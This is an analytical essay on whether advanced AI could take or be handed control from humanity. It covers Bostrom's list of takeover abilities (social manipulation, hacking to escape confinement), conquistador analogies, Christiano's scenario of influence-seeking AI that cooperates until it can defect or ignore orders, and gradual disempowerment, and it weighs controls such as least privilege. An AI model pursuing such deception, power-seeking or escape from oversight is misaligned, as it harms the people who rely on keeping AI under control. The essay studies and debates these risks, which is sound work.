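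Bostrom makes the same comparison in *Superintelligence*. In an earlier short essay with the same title, Bostrom (2009) attributed human dominance to brains rather than muscles or teeth, because brains made complex societies and the accumulation of technology possible. As far as anyone knows, no species has ever been more intelligent than humans by as much as humans are more intelligent than gorillas. The closest rivals were the Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, and nobody knows whether humans outlasted them because of intelligence.

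Whether a more intelligent AI would be more powerful depends on what "intelligence" means. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever other people want or do. Together, these make it true almost by definition that a more intelligent AI would be more powerful. But companies train AI on code, mathematics and conversation, and it is uncertain whether the result will be intelligent in this broad sense. For example, a system could be better at mathematics than any living person and still be bad at persuading a hostile town council to grant a building permit.

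Russell himself rejects a single scale of intelligence for AI. A search engine remembers well but cannot plan, while the reverse is true of a chess program, and he does not expect AI to overtake people at a single moment. An AI with uneven abilities could still defeat people. Chess engines beat every human player even though, as *Generalisation isn't actually that important* points out, they misjudge some positions that people judge correctly.

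In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence leads to greater power. Brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, but the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since elephants are cleverer than mice but mice do perfectly well alongside them.

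Both men are extrapolating from one family of animals, whose history is consistent with a threshold. Bigger brains brought little power until they were good enough for language and for improving on other people's tools, and then they brought a great deal. Bostrom thinks humans are just above that threshold and are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". If so, AI could be much more intelligent than we are, but the extra intelligence would bring another jump in power only if there were a second threshold above us.

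People also start with a degree of control over AI that gorillas never had over humans, because people can design AI systems, test them in a laboratory and decide how many to make. The gorilla problem describes what happens if people lose that control.

### Which superior abilities would matter most

Bostrom's list of "superpowers" breaks general superiority down into six abilities, each with its own use for an AI that wanted control.

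| Ability | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering people and escaping their control |
| Hacking | Stealing computing power and money, and getting out of confinement |
| Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance |
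| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the rest |

An AI need not start with all six abilities, since one that was very good at AI research might use it to acquire the others. But for an AI that gains power through money and other people, strategy and social manipulation matter most, because they are the hardest to buy. A rich client can hire programmers, engineers and traders who can do useful work without knowing what it is for, whereas a hired strategist has to know the plan. Hired recruiters and managers can bring in more staff, but somebody still has to keep the recruiters loyal.

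An AI would need the same two abilities to turn a fortune like Nakamoto's into power over people. It would have to decide whom to approach, in what order, how much to tell them and when to stop pretending to be an ordinary business.

*Superintelligence FAQ* argues that persuasion is a skill like any other, so an AI far more capable than people in general could also be far more persuasive, contrary to the common picture of AI as a brilliant but awkward engineer. This is reasonable, but strategy and persuasion are harder to practise than programming, for AI as for people, because the feedback is slow and ambiguous. A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, while someone who has spent two years winning over an official may never learn which remark succeeded. The world is also too unpredictable for anyone to plan far ahead.

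### Predicting a stronger player

If an AI were better at strategy than its overseers, they might fail to predict its moves. In 2015 the writer Tim Urban made an extreme version of this argument on his blog Wait But Why. He wrote that a chimpanzee can get used to seeing a skyscraper but will never grasp that people built it. He concluded that we cannot know what a superintelligence would do or what the consequences would be for us.

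The claim that people can predict nothing about a more intelligent rival goes too far, and it would undermine warnings of disaster as much as reassurances. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the website Arbital, gives a more careful version. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict its every move, but they could predict that it would usually win.

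Arbital adds a thought experiment in which you estimate, at every turn, how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and a second program picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On any single turn, your predictions for the two programs would be the same. Yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random program, because a move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the random program makes it, but probably better than you realized if Deep Blue does.

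An overseer who receives a strange instruction from an AI manager has the same difficulty. The instruction may be a mistake or part of a plan the overseer cannot follow, and the overseer cannot tell which from its strangeness alone. It would help to know how good the AI is at this kind of work. It would also help to know what the AI is trying to achieve, which in chess is known before the game starts.

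The comparison has other limits. A careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, however intelligent, because the game is too simple for greater intelligence to help. Even in chess, people can understand most superhuman play. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes how AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Experts can follow most of its moves, and it lost 24 of 1,200 games against another engine. The essay adds that a superintelligence would still need a source of energy, and would probably use equipment that people would recognise to get it.

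The same essay argues that superior skill cannot make up for a large enough disadvantage in material. It estimates that AlphaZero without its queen would have an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, of about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, has since made it possible to test such estimates. Several people working independently of the main Leela project have adapted the engine to start with pieces missing, in some versions with networks trained for the handicap. The results below come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Blitz gives each player a few minutes for the whole game, and bullet even less.

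| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time limit | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet | Drew the match |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, another leading grandmaster | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| Rook | Strong players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

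By December 2025, a person had to be nearly as strong as an international master, a title that requires a rating of about 2400, to break even in blitz chess against the engine playing without its queen. The estimate of 1500 is therefore about 900 points too low for fast games.

In slow games it may be much closer. At rook odds, the engine's performance rating was 2909 against top grandmasters in blitz but only 2321 in Jerusalem, where its opponents had an hour and a half and it still moved at blitz speed. The extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans, and a player rated 600 points higher can expect to score about 97 per cent. If time helps as much at queen odds, which these matches did not test, the break-even rating in slow chess is around 1800 and a grandmaster would still win easily.

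So a player with extra material can beat a more skilled opponent, and does so more often when given time to think. This is good news for people, who start with nearly all the world's money, weapons and buildings, a far larger advantage than a queen. In Jerusalem, however, nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by another engine, and some people lost with accuracies of 90 to 92 per cent. The engine kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something.

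The comparison with chess also leaves out that employees, voters and soldiers, unlike chess pieces, can change sides. This omission matters most to the argument about money and other people. An AI that persuades a company's staff to work for it gains their help and takes that help away from its opponents at the same time.

### States, markets and corporations

Boeing can build an airliner, which no single person can do, and a market sets millions of prices that no planner could work out. If institutions like these are already more capable than any individual, then people have lived with superior rivals for centuries and mostly stayed in charge.

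Bostrom separates three ways of being superintelligent: thinking faster, combining many minds, and thinking better. *Are corporations superintelligent?*, an introductory article from AISafety.info, says corporations come closest to the second, though Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than today's organisations. A large staff helps most with work that managers can divide up, and much less when one mind has to hold the whole problem. The essay on AlphaZero illustrates this with chess. Its author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won one.

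Institutions also consist of people. A minister's order passes through officials who can delay, leak or refuse it, and who have to sleep and will eventually retire. The institution needs its people alive and reasonably healthy, and it can't make decisions much faster than they can discuss them. An AI that ran a company staffed by other AIs would be free of most of these restraints.

Human organisations have taken control from millions of people, with other people doing the work. The East India Company, a private business, came to rule much of India with an army made up mostly of Indian soldiers, and the people it ruled could not vote it out or close it down. The British state took over its territories in 1858, after a major rebellion. Stalin's state also left its subjects with no way to correct it. These cases show that such control can end, partly because the organisations depended on human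 soldiers and officials, and because their leaders were mortal.

Others think AI is a social technology and not a rival to humanity. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) calls it fundamentally misconceived to discuss large models as intelligent agents. *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares the models with libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies, and treats AI as another stage in a long industrial revolution.

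This is a good description of a model that summarises what people have written. It fits less well once a company gives the model a bank card, a goal and a week to work on it, as people now do with AI agents. The comparison with bureaucracies is not very reassuring either, because bureaucracies have often taken decisions away from the people they were supposed to serve.

### Culture as the source of human power

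The gorilla problem rests on the idea that humans are dominant because of their minds. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human dominance mostly to culture, meaning the knowledge, tools and habits of cooperation that people have accumulated over many generations and that nobody could have invented alone. One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers were as intelligent as anyone and ate the same fern, nardoo, as the Aboriginal people, but they didn't know how to prepare it safely.

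Readers discussing Bostrom's list in *Superintelligence 8* had a similar dispute. One argued that human brains had hardly changed in 20,000 years while human power had grown enormously, so intelligence alone could not explain the growth. Another replied that people with stone tools had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both are right, because culture explains most of what people have gained since then, and some difference in the brain explains why chimpanzees never began to do the same. Bostrom also gives culture a role. In his account of the rise of technology, he writes that more people meant more ideas and that denser populations spread them more readily.

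*Superintelligence FAQ* argues that an AI would have the whole of human civilisation to use. This is its reply to the objection that, if power comes from culture, a lone genius is not very dangerous. The FAQ illustrates the objection with a man dropped among lions with no materials to build anything, who would not last long, however completely humans dominate lions.

That reply is stronger now than when it appeared in 2016. Developers train language models on a large part of everything people have written, so a new model starts with more of human culture than any person could read in a lifetime. Once a developer has trained one model to do something, they can also give that ability to a million copies within hours.

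The point still applies in part to AI. A lot of know-how never gets written down, such as which supplier lies about delivery dates. A model's parameters mostly stay fixed after training, so what one copy learns on a job reaches the others only through shared notes or further training. People can inspect the notes and control the training. Cooperation also rests on reputations, contracts and courts, which a newcomer cannot inherit by reading, so an AI could read everything about banks and still not have any bank's trust.

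People also have the same libraries, so inherited culture only brings an AI level with them. To surpass them, it would have to combine fields that no one person knows or spread new skills faster. On Henrich's account, then, an AI would be most dangerous while it had free access to human society, and much weaker without it. That makes other people even more important to the argument than the gorilla problem suggests.

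### Small groups that conquered large societies

If a few hundred people have overthrown an empire, then it is not new for a small group to overthrow a much larger one, and doing so does not require a superior species. Daniel Kokotajlo collects three such cases from the early sixteenth century in a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the emperor's own capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000. The inhabitants drove him out, but he returned with a much larger army and took the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its ruler, Atahualpa, at a meeting held under promises of peace. About 40,000 Inca troops stood nearby, according to *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a Macmillan textbook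 chapter. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from richer opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, thinks better technology explains only part of the Spanish and Portuguese conquests, since armoured men could still die and gunpowder ran out. He guesses that the rest was diplomatic and strategic skill, which the invaders had gained by doing this kind of thing before, while their victims had no experience of it. He concludes that an AI might take over without godlike technology if it were somewhat more cunning than its opponents and the circumstances were mildly favourable.

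Historians give more weight to disease and internal division, which had little to do with cunning. Smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán and badly weakened its army. *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, from another Macmillan textbook, ranks the epidemic alongside military resources and strategy as a cause of the city's fall. In Peru, an epidemic had helped cause the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. Many subject peoples hated Aztec rule, and the Spanish found allies among them and among the Incas.

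Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés was well into his campaign, that it also struck his allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. He accepts that disease may have helped by causing chaos that the invaders could exploit. His reply seems fair for Mexico but weaker for Peru, where the chaos began before the invasion. Afonso was taking ports rather than whole empires, which is easier to do with ships.

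Kokotajlo also thinks the conquerors had few failures compared with their successes, but there were some. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later landed about 300 men in Florida, and four survived. He had the same technology as Cortés and much of the same experience.

Cortés's allies were the main difference. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The allies had their own reasons to fight and may well have thought they were using him. Afterwards the Spanish broke their treaties with the allies and ruled them too.

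The conquests are weak evidence that a superior mind defeats inferior ones, because everyone involved was human, and germs and old grievances contributed much to the victories. They are much better evidence for the argument about influence, because they show an outsider with few resources of his own gaining power through other people's quarrels. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look less like humans fighting robots than like humans fighting humans with AI advisers, with the advisers ending up as the real rulers.

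An AI would find it harder to use the same trick twice than the Spanish conquerors did. Pizarro's plan closely resembled what Cortés had done in Mexico, and it worked partly because Atahualpa had never heard about Cortés's conquest. News of an AI that had tricked one government would reach the others within hours, which would help them resist a second attempt, provided that the first one failed or stayed small.

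### What a lack of precedent implies

None of the three challenges provides a true precedent. Institutions depend on people, AI can partly inherit culture, and the conquistadors were not a more intelligent species than the people they conquered. The claim of novelty mostly holds, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to.

According to Wait But Why, Bostrom argues that natural disasters are unlikely to wipe people out in the next century because they have not done so in 100,000 years. If nature had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity in each century, the chance of surviving a thousand centuries would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a century, it would be 37 per cent. Humanity's survival is therefore strong evidence against the higher figure, though we should discount it somewhat because only survivors can make this calculation.

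Humanity has never faced a rival more intelligent than people. Its chance of surviving that danger until now was therefore 100 per cent, whether the danger per century would be tiny or overwhelming, so its survival doesn't show which is true. Anyone who says that humanity has always coped is relying on evidence about other dangers.

But the same arithmetic doesn't support a prediction of disaster. The first heart transplant and the first Moon landing were also unprecedented. A high estimate of the danger needs other support, such as evidence that AI systems pursue aims their developers never intended, or that people fail to stop them when they do. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves unsettled.

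Because humanity has never faced a more intelligent rival, it has had no practice against one. Xiong was losing to the engine after his first day and won the challenge after many more games, helped by earlier games against a version that played without its queen. People can practise on today's AI systems in much the same way, while mistakes still do little harm. But they cannot know how much of what they learn will still work against a system that is better at strategy than they are, and they might not get a second chance if they lose the first serious contest with one.

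## The case that people will hand control over without a seizure of power

People could also lose control without any contest against an AI. If firms, governments and individuals each gave AI the work and decisions that it handled better than they did, they might eventually be unable to take them back. This could happen even if no AI plotted or wanted power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this, arguing that the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction, even if each AI did what its owner asked.

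### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why large institutions give people what they want as often as they do. One is deliberate control, since people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The other is that institutions depend on people. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can neglect people for long. They call this "implicit" alignment. It may matter more than voting, and people easily overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

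In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and can afford it because of their own paid work. If AI and the machines it directs did all this work more cheaply, most of the money would stop going to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

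Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be able to do much of the new work as well. In a simple model they present, wages rise during the first stage of automation and collapse shortly before AI can do everything. If that is right, good wages in the early years are weak evidence of what comes later.

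States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues partly credit this need for the spread of schools and voting rights, because governments wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to run the secret police, and those people can refuse orders, at least until AI can do their jobs.

Culture has depended on people because ideas could spread only through human minds, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI can now write, recommend and pass on ideas, including to other AI systems, which weakens that limit. The paper's example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies will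 now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney first spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture no longer needs a human audience, and the economic part of the argument is stronger.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the three systems can spread harm as well as correct it. For example, a government could tax AI firms and support the people they had put out of work, but firms could also use their profits to influence the law and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did. Relying on the state to repair the economy also makes people more dependent on the state continuing to serve their interests.

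### A state that lives on AI firms

Suppose a country has a national income of 100, with 60 in wages and 40 in profits, and its government taxes both at 30 per cent. AI then triples the national income while total wages halve. The tax rate stays the same, and the government pays half of its revenue to citizens. The figures are invented and leave out any income citizens get from shares.

| | Before | After |
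|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 270, nearly all from AI firms |
| Government revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Revenue lost if all workers strike for a month | about 8% | under 1% |
| Citizens' wages after tax | 42 | 21 |
| Government payments to citizens | 0 | 45 |

Citizens are better off, with an income of 66 instead of 42. But about two thirds of that income now comes from the government, which hardly needs them in return. A month-long general strike would once have stopped production, and the government would have lost a twelfth of its annual revenue. Now the AI firms would keep working, and the government would lose little revenue. If bad schools made workers 10 per cent less productive, the government would once have lost 6 per cent of its revenue through lower taxes on wages, but would now lose 1 per cent.

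The AI firms provide about 90 per cent of the government's revenue, so when they oppose a law that most citizens want, the government has more to fear from the firms than from the citizens. The firms can also spend part of their profits on lobbying and on the media through which citizens learn about the law. Each change makes the others harder to correct, because citizens with less economic leverage have less political leverage, and a government that depends on AI firms is less likely to restrain their influence on public debate.

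Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the rulers can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy long before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, so a state's source of income does not alone determine how it treats its people. But most Norwegian adults still work, and Norwegians still staff the ministries, the police and the army. AI could replace that work as well as the taxes that oil partly replaced. Norway suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state loses one kind of dependence on its people, but no country has yet lost nearly all of them.

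### Why each handover makes sense to whoever makes it

Suppose an AI places a thousand orders a day for a retailer and a human buyer can check fifty of them, so checking them all takes twenty buyers. If the mistakes the buyers catch would cost less than their wages, the retailer saves money by letting them go, and a rival that keeps its buyers has to charge more. The retailer could keep one buyer to veto any order that seemed strange, but as the AI improved, that buyer would veto more and more of its best orders.

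Both retailers are acting reasonably. Each dismissal leaves people with slightly less say over what the economy produces, but no one records this shared loss in their accounts.

Other pressures also favor replacing people with AI. Copying an AI is cheaper than training a person. Employers who hire people must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social insurance that mostly don't apply to AI. And once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, so firms that later want to hire people have fewer to choose from. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies automate to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those close deals faster. Eventually, a network of companies might keep trading with no human workers or customers.

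States face similar pressure from their rivals. A government that insisted that humans make decisions in its army or economic planning could fall behind one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

AI companies provide some evidence of this pressure. OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), an article about the company's use of AI to build better AI. Days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the leading developers to slow down together, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). People who run a company could slow it down without waiting for others, so their request for a joint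 slowdown suggests they think slowing down alone would hurt them too much. However, a company near the front also has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down at once.

### Christiano's earlier version

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). His argument starts with the difficulty of measuring some goals. An AI can try thousands of messages on Bob and keep the ones that make him more likely to vote for Alice. It cannot use the same trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure that. Similarly, reducing reported crimes is easier than reducing actual crimes, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their real control over resources.

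Christiano expects AI to make people much better at reaching measurable goals, and to widen the gap between those goals and what they really want. In his scenario, people at first notice when a measure goes wrong and replace it. Eventually this becomes too complicated for them, so they hand it to AI as well, and that AI also pursues a measurable goal. Investors still own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having an effect. Some states do slow down, but they fall behind. Because people get richer for a time, there may never be a moment when most of them agree that things have gone wrong.

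In the second part of his essay, Christiano adds AI systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as doing so brings them more influence, much like the patient AI that Karnofsky imagines. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail at once, and people depend on them too much to recover. The influence-seeking systems no longer have any reason to cooperate. People could also lose control quietly, if military leaders one day give an order and their automated forces ignore it. Either way, gradual disempowerment would have prepared the way for a takeover.

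Christiano says this could happen if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could still lose control even if developers succeed, which is a more alarming claim and harder to defend.

### How much AI companies already delegate

Companies that build AI probably delegate more to it than anyone else does, and in 2026 they began to publish figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work. Soni (2026), in the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, attributes the scale to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, and gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March.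 Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work and was not fully autonomous in any of it.

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month. The company says it screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is over 21,000 blocked decisions in a month. A billion decisions a month is nearly 400 a second, far too many for people to read, so the people supervising these agents must be relying on software for most of the screening.

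Claude writes a larger share of Anthropic's code than the share of research it leads. As of May 2026, it had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. These figures measure who wrote the code, but someone else may have decided what it should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

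The division between planning and execution may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

OpenAI says its agents do three days' work for every day a human researcher works, according to Kahn's article. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

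The figures show that delegation can grow from almost nothing to a large share of the work within months, at least among people who know AI well and are keen to use it. A hospital or a tax office may take much longer. The figures don't show a loss of control, because a company that can still switch off its agents can take back the work it handed over.

Outsiders also have few ways to check them. The evaluation group METR examined confidential evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

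### Whether votes and ownership are enough

One objection is that people would keep their legal authority. Voters could still remove a government and shareholders could still dismiss a board, even if AI did the work. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work and no military service, yet many governments treat them generously, largely because they vote.

Pensioners, however, live among workers, soldiers and officials who are their children and who expect to grow old themselves. If hardly anyone's labour mattered, people would have only their votes to keep governments responsive. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while ministers increasingly rely on AI advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A minister who cannot check the advice, or find out whether anyone has carried out an order, has less power in practice than the constitution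 grants.

Ownership has limits too. The paper cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. Many of those families stayed rich for generations, but they suffered what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment, in which people may live well while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI firms outbid them for land and energy. Legal authority probably protects people better against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment, because voters notice when they cannot afford food but might not notice, or much mind, a slow loss of influence while their incomes were rising.

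### Whether people would resist and take decisions back

The retailer that dismissed its twenty buyers could rehire them a month later. But after ten years the buyers would have retired or found other work, nobody would have trained new ones, and the retailer's suppliers might deal only with machines. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By that stage, he said, people would have no other workers to turn to, and the AI systems could stop them from reversing the change.

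In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that society would lose control to AI without resistance. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for counting only the feedback that makes matters worse and for treating technology as driving events while people are passive. Jedlička argues that people who expect to lose out organise, their opponents organise against them, and countries adopt a technology at different speeds. Beliefs also affect the outcome, as in a bank run, where a false rumour of bankruptcy can make the bank fail. The loss of control could therefore take different routes, stop or reverse.

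This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition. They discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation, and they think people can still intervene, but they argue that AI weakens these tools. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and a protest worries a government whose police might side with the crowd. If they are right, resistance is most likely to succeed early, when people still have leverage but the harm is hard to see.

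Jedlička shows that more futures are possible than the gradual scenarios allow for, but does not estimate how strong opposition would be compared with competition between firms and states. The alternative is not very comforting either, because Jedlička thinks the worst disruption might come from conflicts set off by the expectation that advanced AI will arrive.

### Whether aligned AI would defend its users

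If everyone had an AI that faithfully served them, it could bargain on their behalf and warn them when they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose such "AI delegates", along with taxes on AI revenue and rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions.

But a faithful AI adviser to the retailer would recommend dismissing the buyers, because that benefits the retailer. Its rival's adviser would recommend the same. Each AI would do its job well, but together they would produce a result that none of their users had wanted.

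People sometimes solve such problems with agreements, and good AI would make agreements easier to negotiate and monitor, an advantage earlier societies lacked. But agreements would work only if the strongest parties preferred them to winning, and people with little money might have to make do with weaker delegates. So aligned AI would be a strong answer to Christiano's scenario, which assumes alignment has failed, but only a partial answer to Kulveit and colleagues.

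### How this route differs from takeover

| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | AI systems that seek power, and the people who help them | Firms, governments and individuals, each for their own reasons |
| How fast | Long, quiet preparation, then perhaps days or months | Probably years or decades |
| What would be a warning | An AI deceives its overseers, copies itself or hides money | People find it ever more costly to work or decide without AI |

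*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. A gradual loss could still happen quickly. Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates a 50 per cent chance that humanity will cede control step by step in a way that leads to its extinction, and places most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This personal estimate is far higher than the arguments above can support by themselves, since they don't establish how quickly AI would replace people or how hard people would resist.

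One clear case of an AI hiding money from its operators could persuade a government to act. Gradual disempowerment may never produce such a case, so Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting it by tracking statistics such as AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount that AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. But most of these would also rise if AI made people richer and left them firmly in charge. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is ambiguous in the same way.

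*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more relevant measures, meant to help show whether human oversight of AI research keeps pace as AI speeds it up. A more direct test would be for a company to run one department without its AI agents for a day each year and record the cost. If the cost kept rising until managers refused to hold the exercise, that would be a warning that the company was losing the ability to take the work back, even if every agent had behaved perfectly.

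## The case that intelligence does not bring power so easily

Most sceptics in this debate expect AI to become very capable but doubt that this will make it powerful, because an AI also needs access, money and people's cooperation. If they are right, an AI could be better than anyone alive at mathematics and programming and still control very little.

### Capability and power

The best-known case of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades. They think people can stay in control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

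Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to keep very capable systems from gaining much power. Many people who worry about superintelligence instead assume that such an AI would become powerful, so they try to make sure it has the right aims.

Kapoor and Narayanan define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and two copies of the same model can have very different amounts of it. Suppose a bank uses one copy to answer customers' questions and another to make payments. The copies are equally intelligent, but only the second can empty an account, because the bank gave it permission to move money. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend *least privilege*, a rule from computer security that gives each program only the access its task requires. The bank could also make payments reversible for a day, or install a circuit breaker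 that stops all payments when their total passes a limit.

This challenges the argument's first premise, which assumes the AI has a remote worker's access. Kapoor and Narayanan add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. If a bank requires a manager's signature on large payments, a more intelligent AI still needs the manager to sign.

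An AI might get people's help by persuasion, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that control will be much easier if AI never becomes superhumanly persuasive. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But an AI could get a lot of help without asking anyone to act against their interests. A landlord who rents a building to an unknown client at a good price is acting in his own interest, as far as he can tell.

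The most important reply is that companies give AI more access because it is profitable. For example, a payments system that requires a signature is slower than one that doesn't. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that people who have to approve every decision either start approving without real review or lose out to a less safe competitor, and that companies will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish. But they expect this to be limited, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable.

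Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence from self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, has the best safety results and leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. So recklessness can hurt a company, at least when an accident is easy to trace to a manufacturer. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the products cause and regulators have been slow to act. An AI that quietly gained influence would be more like social media, because there would be no crash to investigate.

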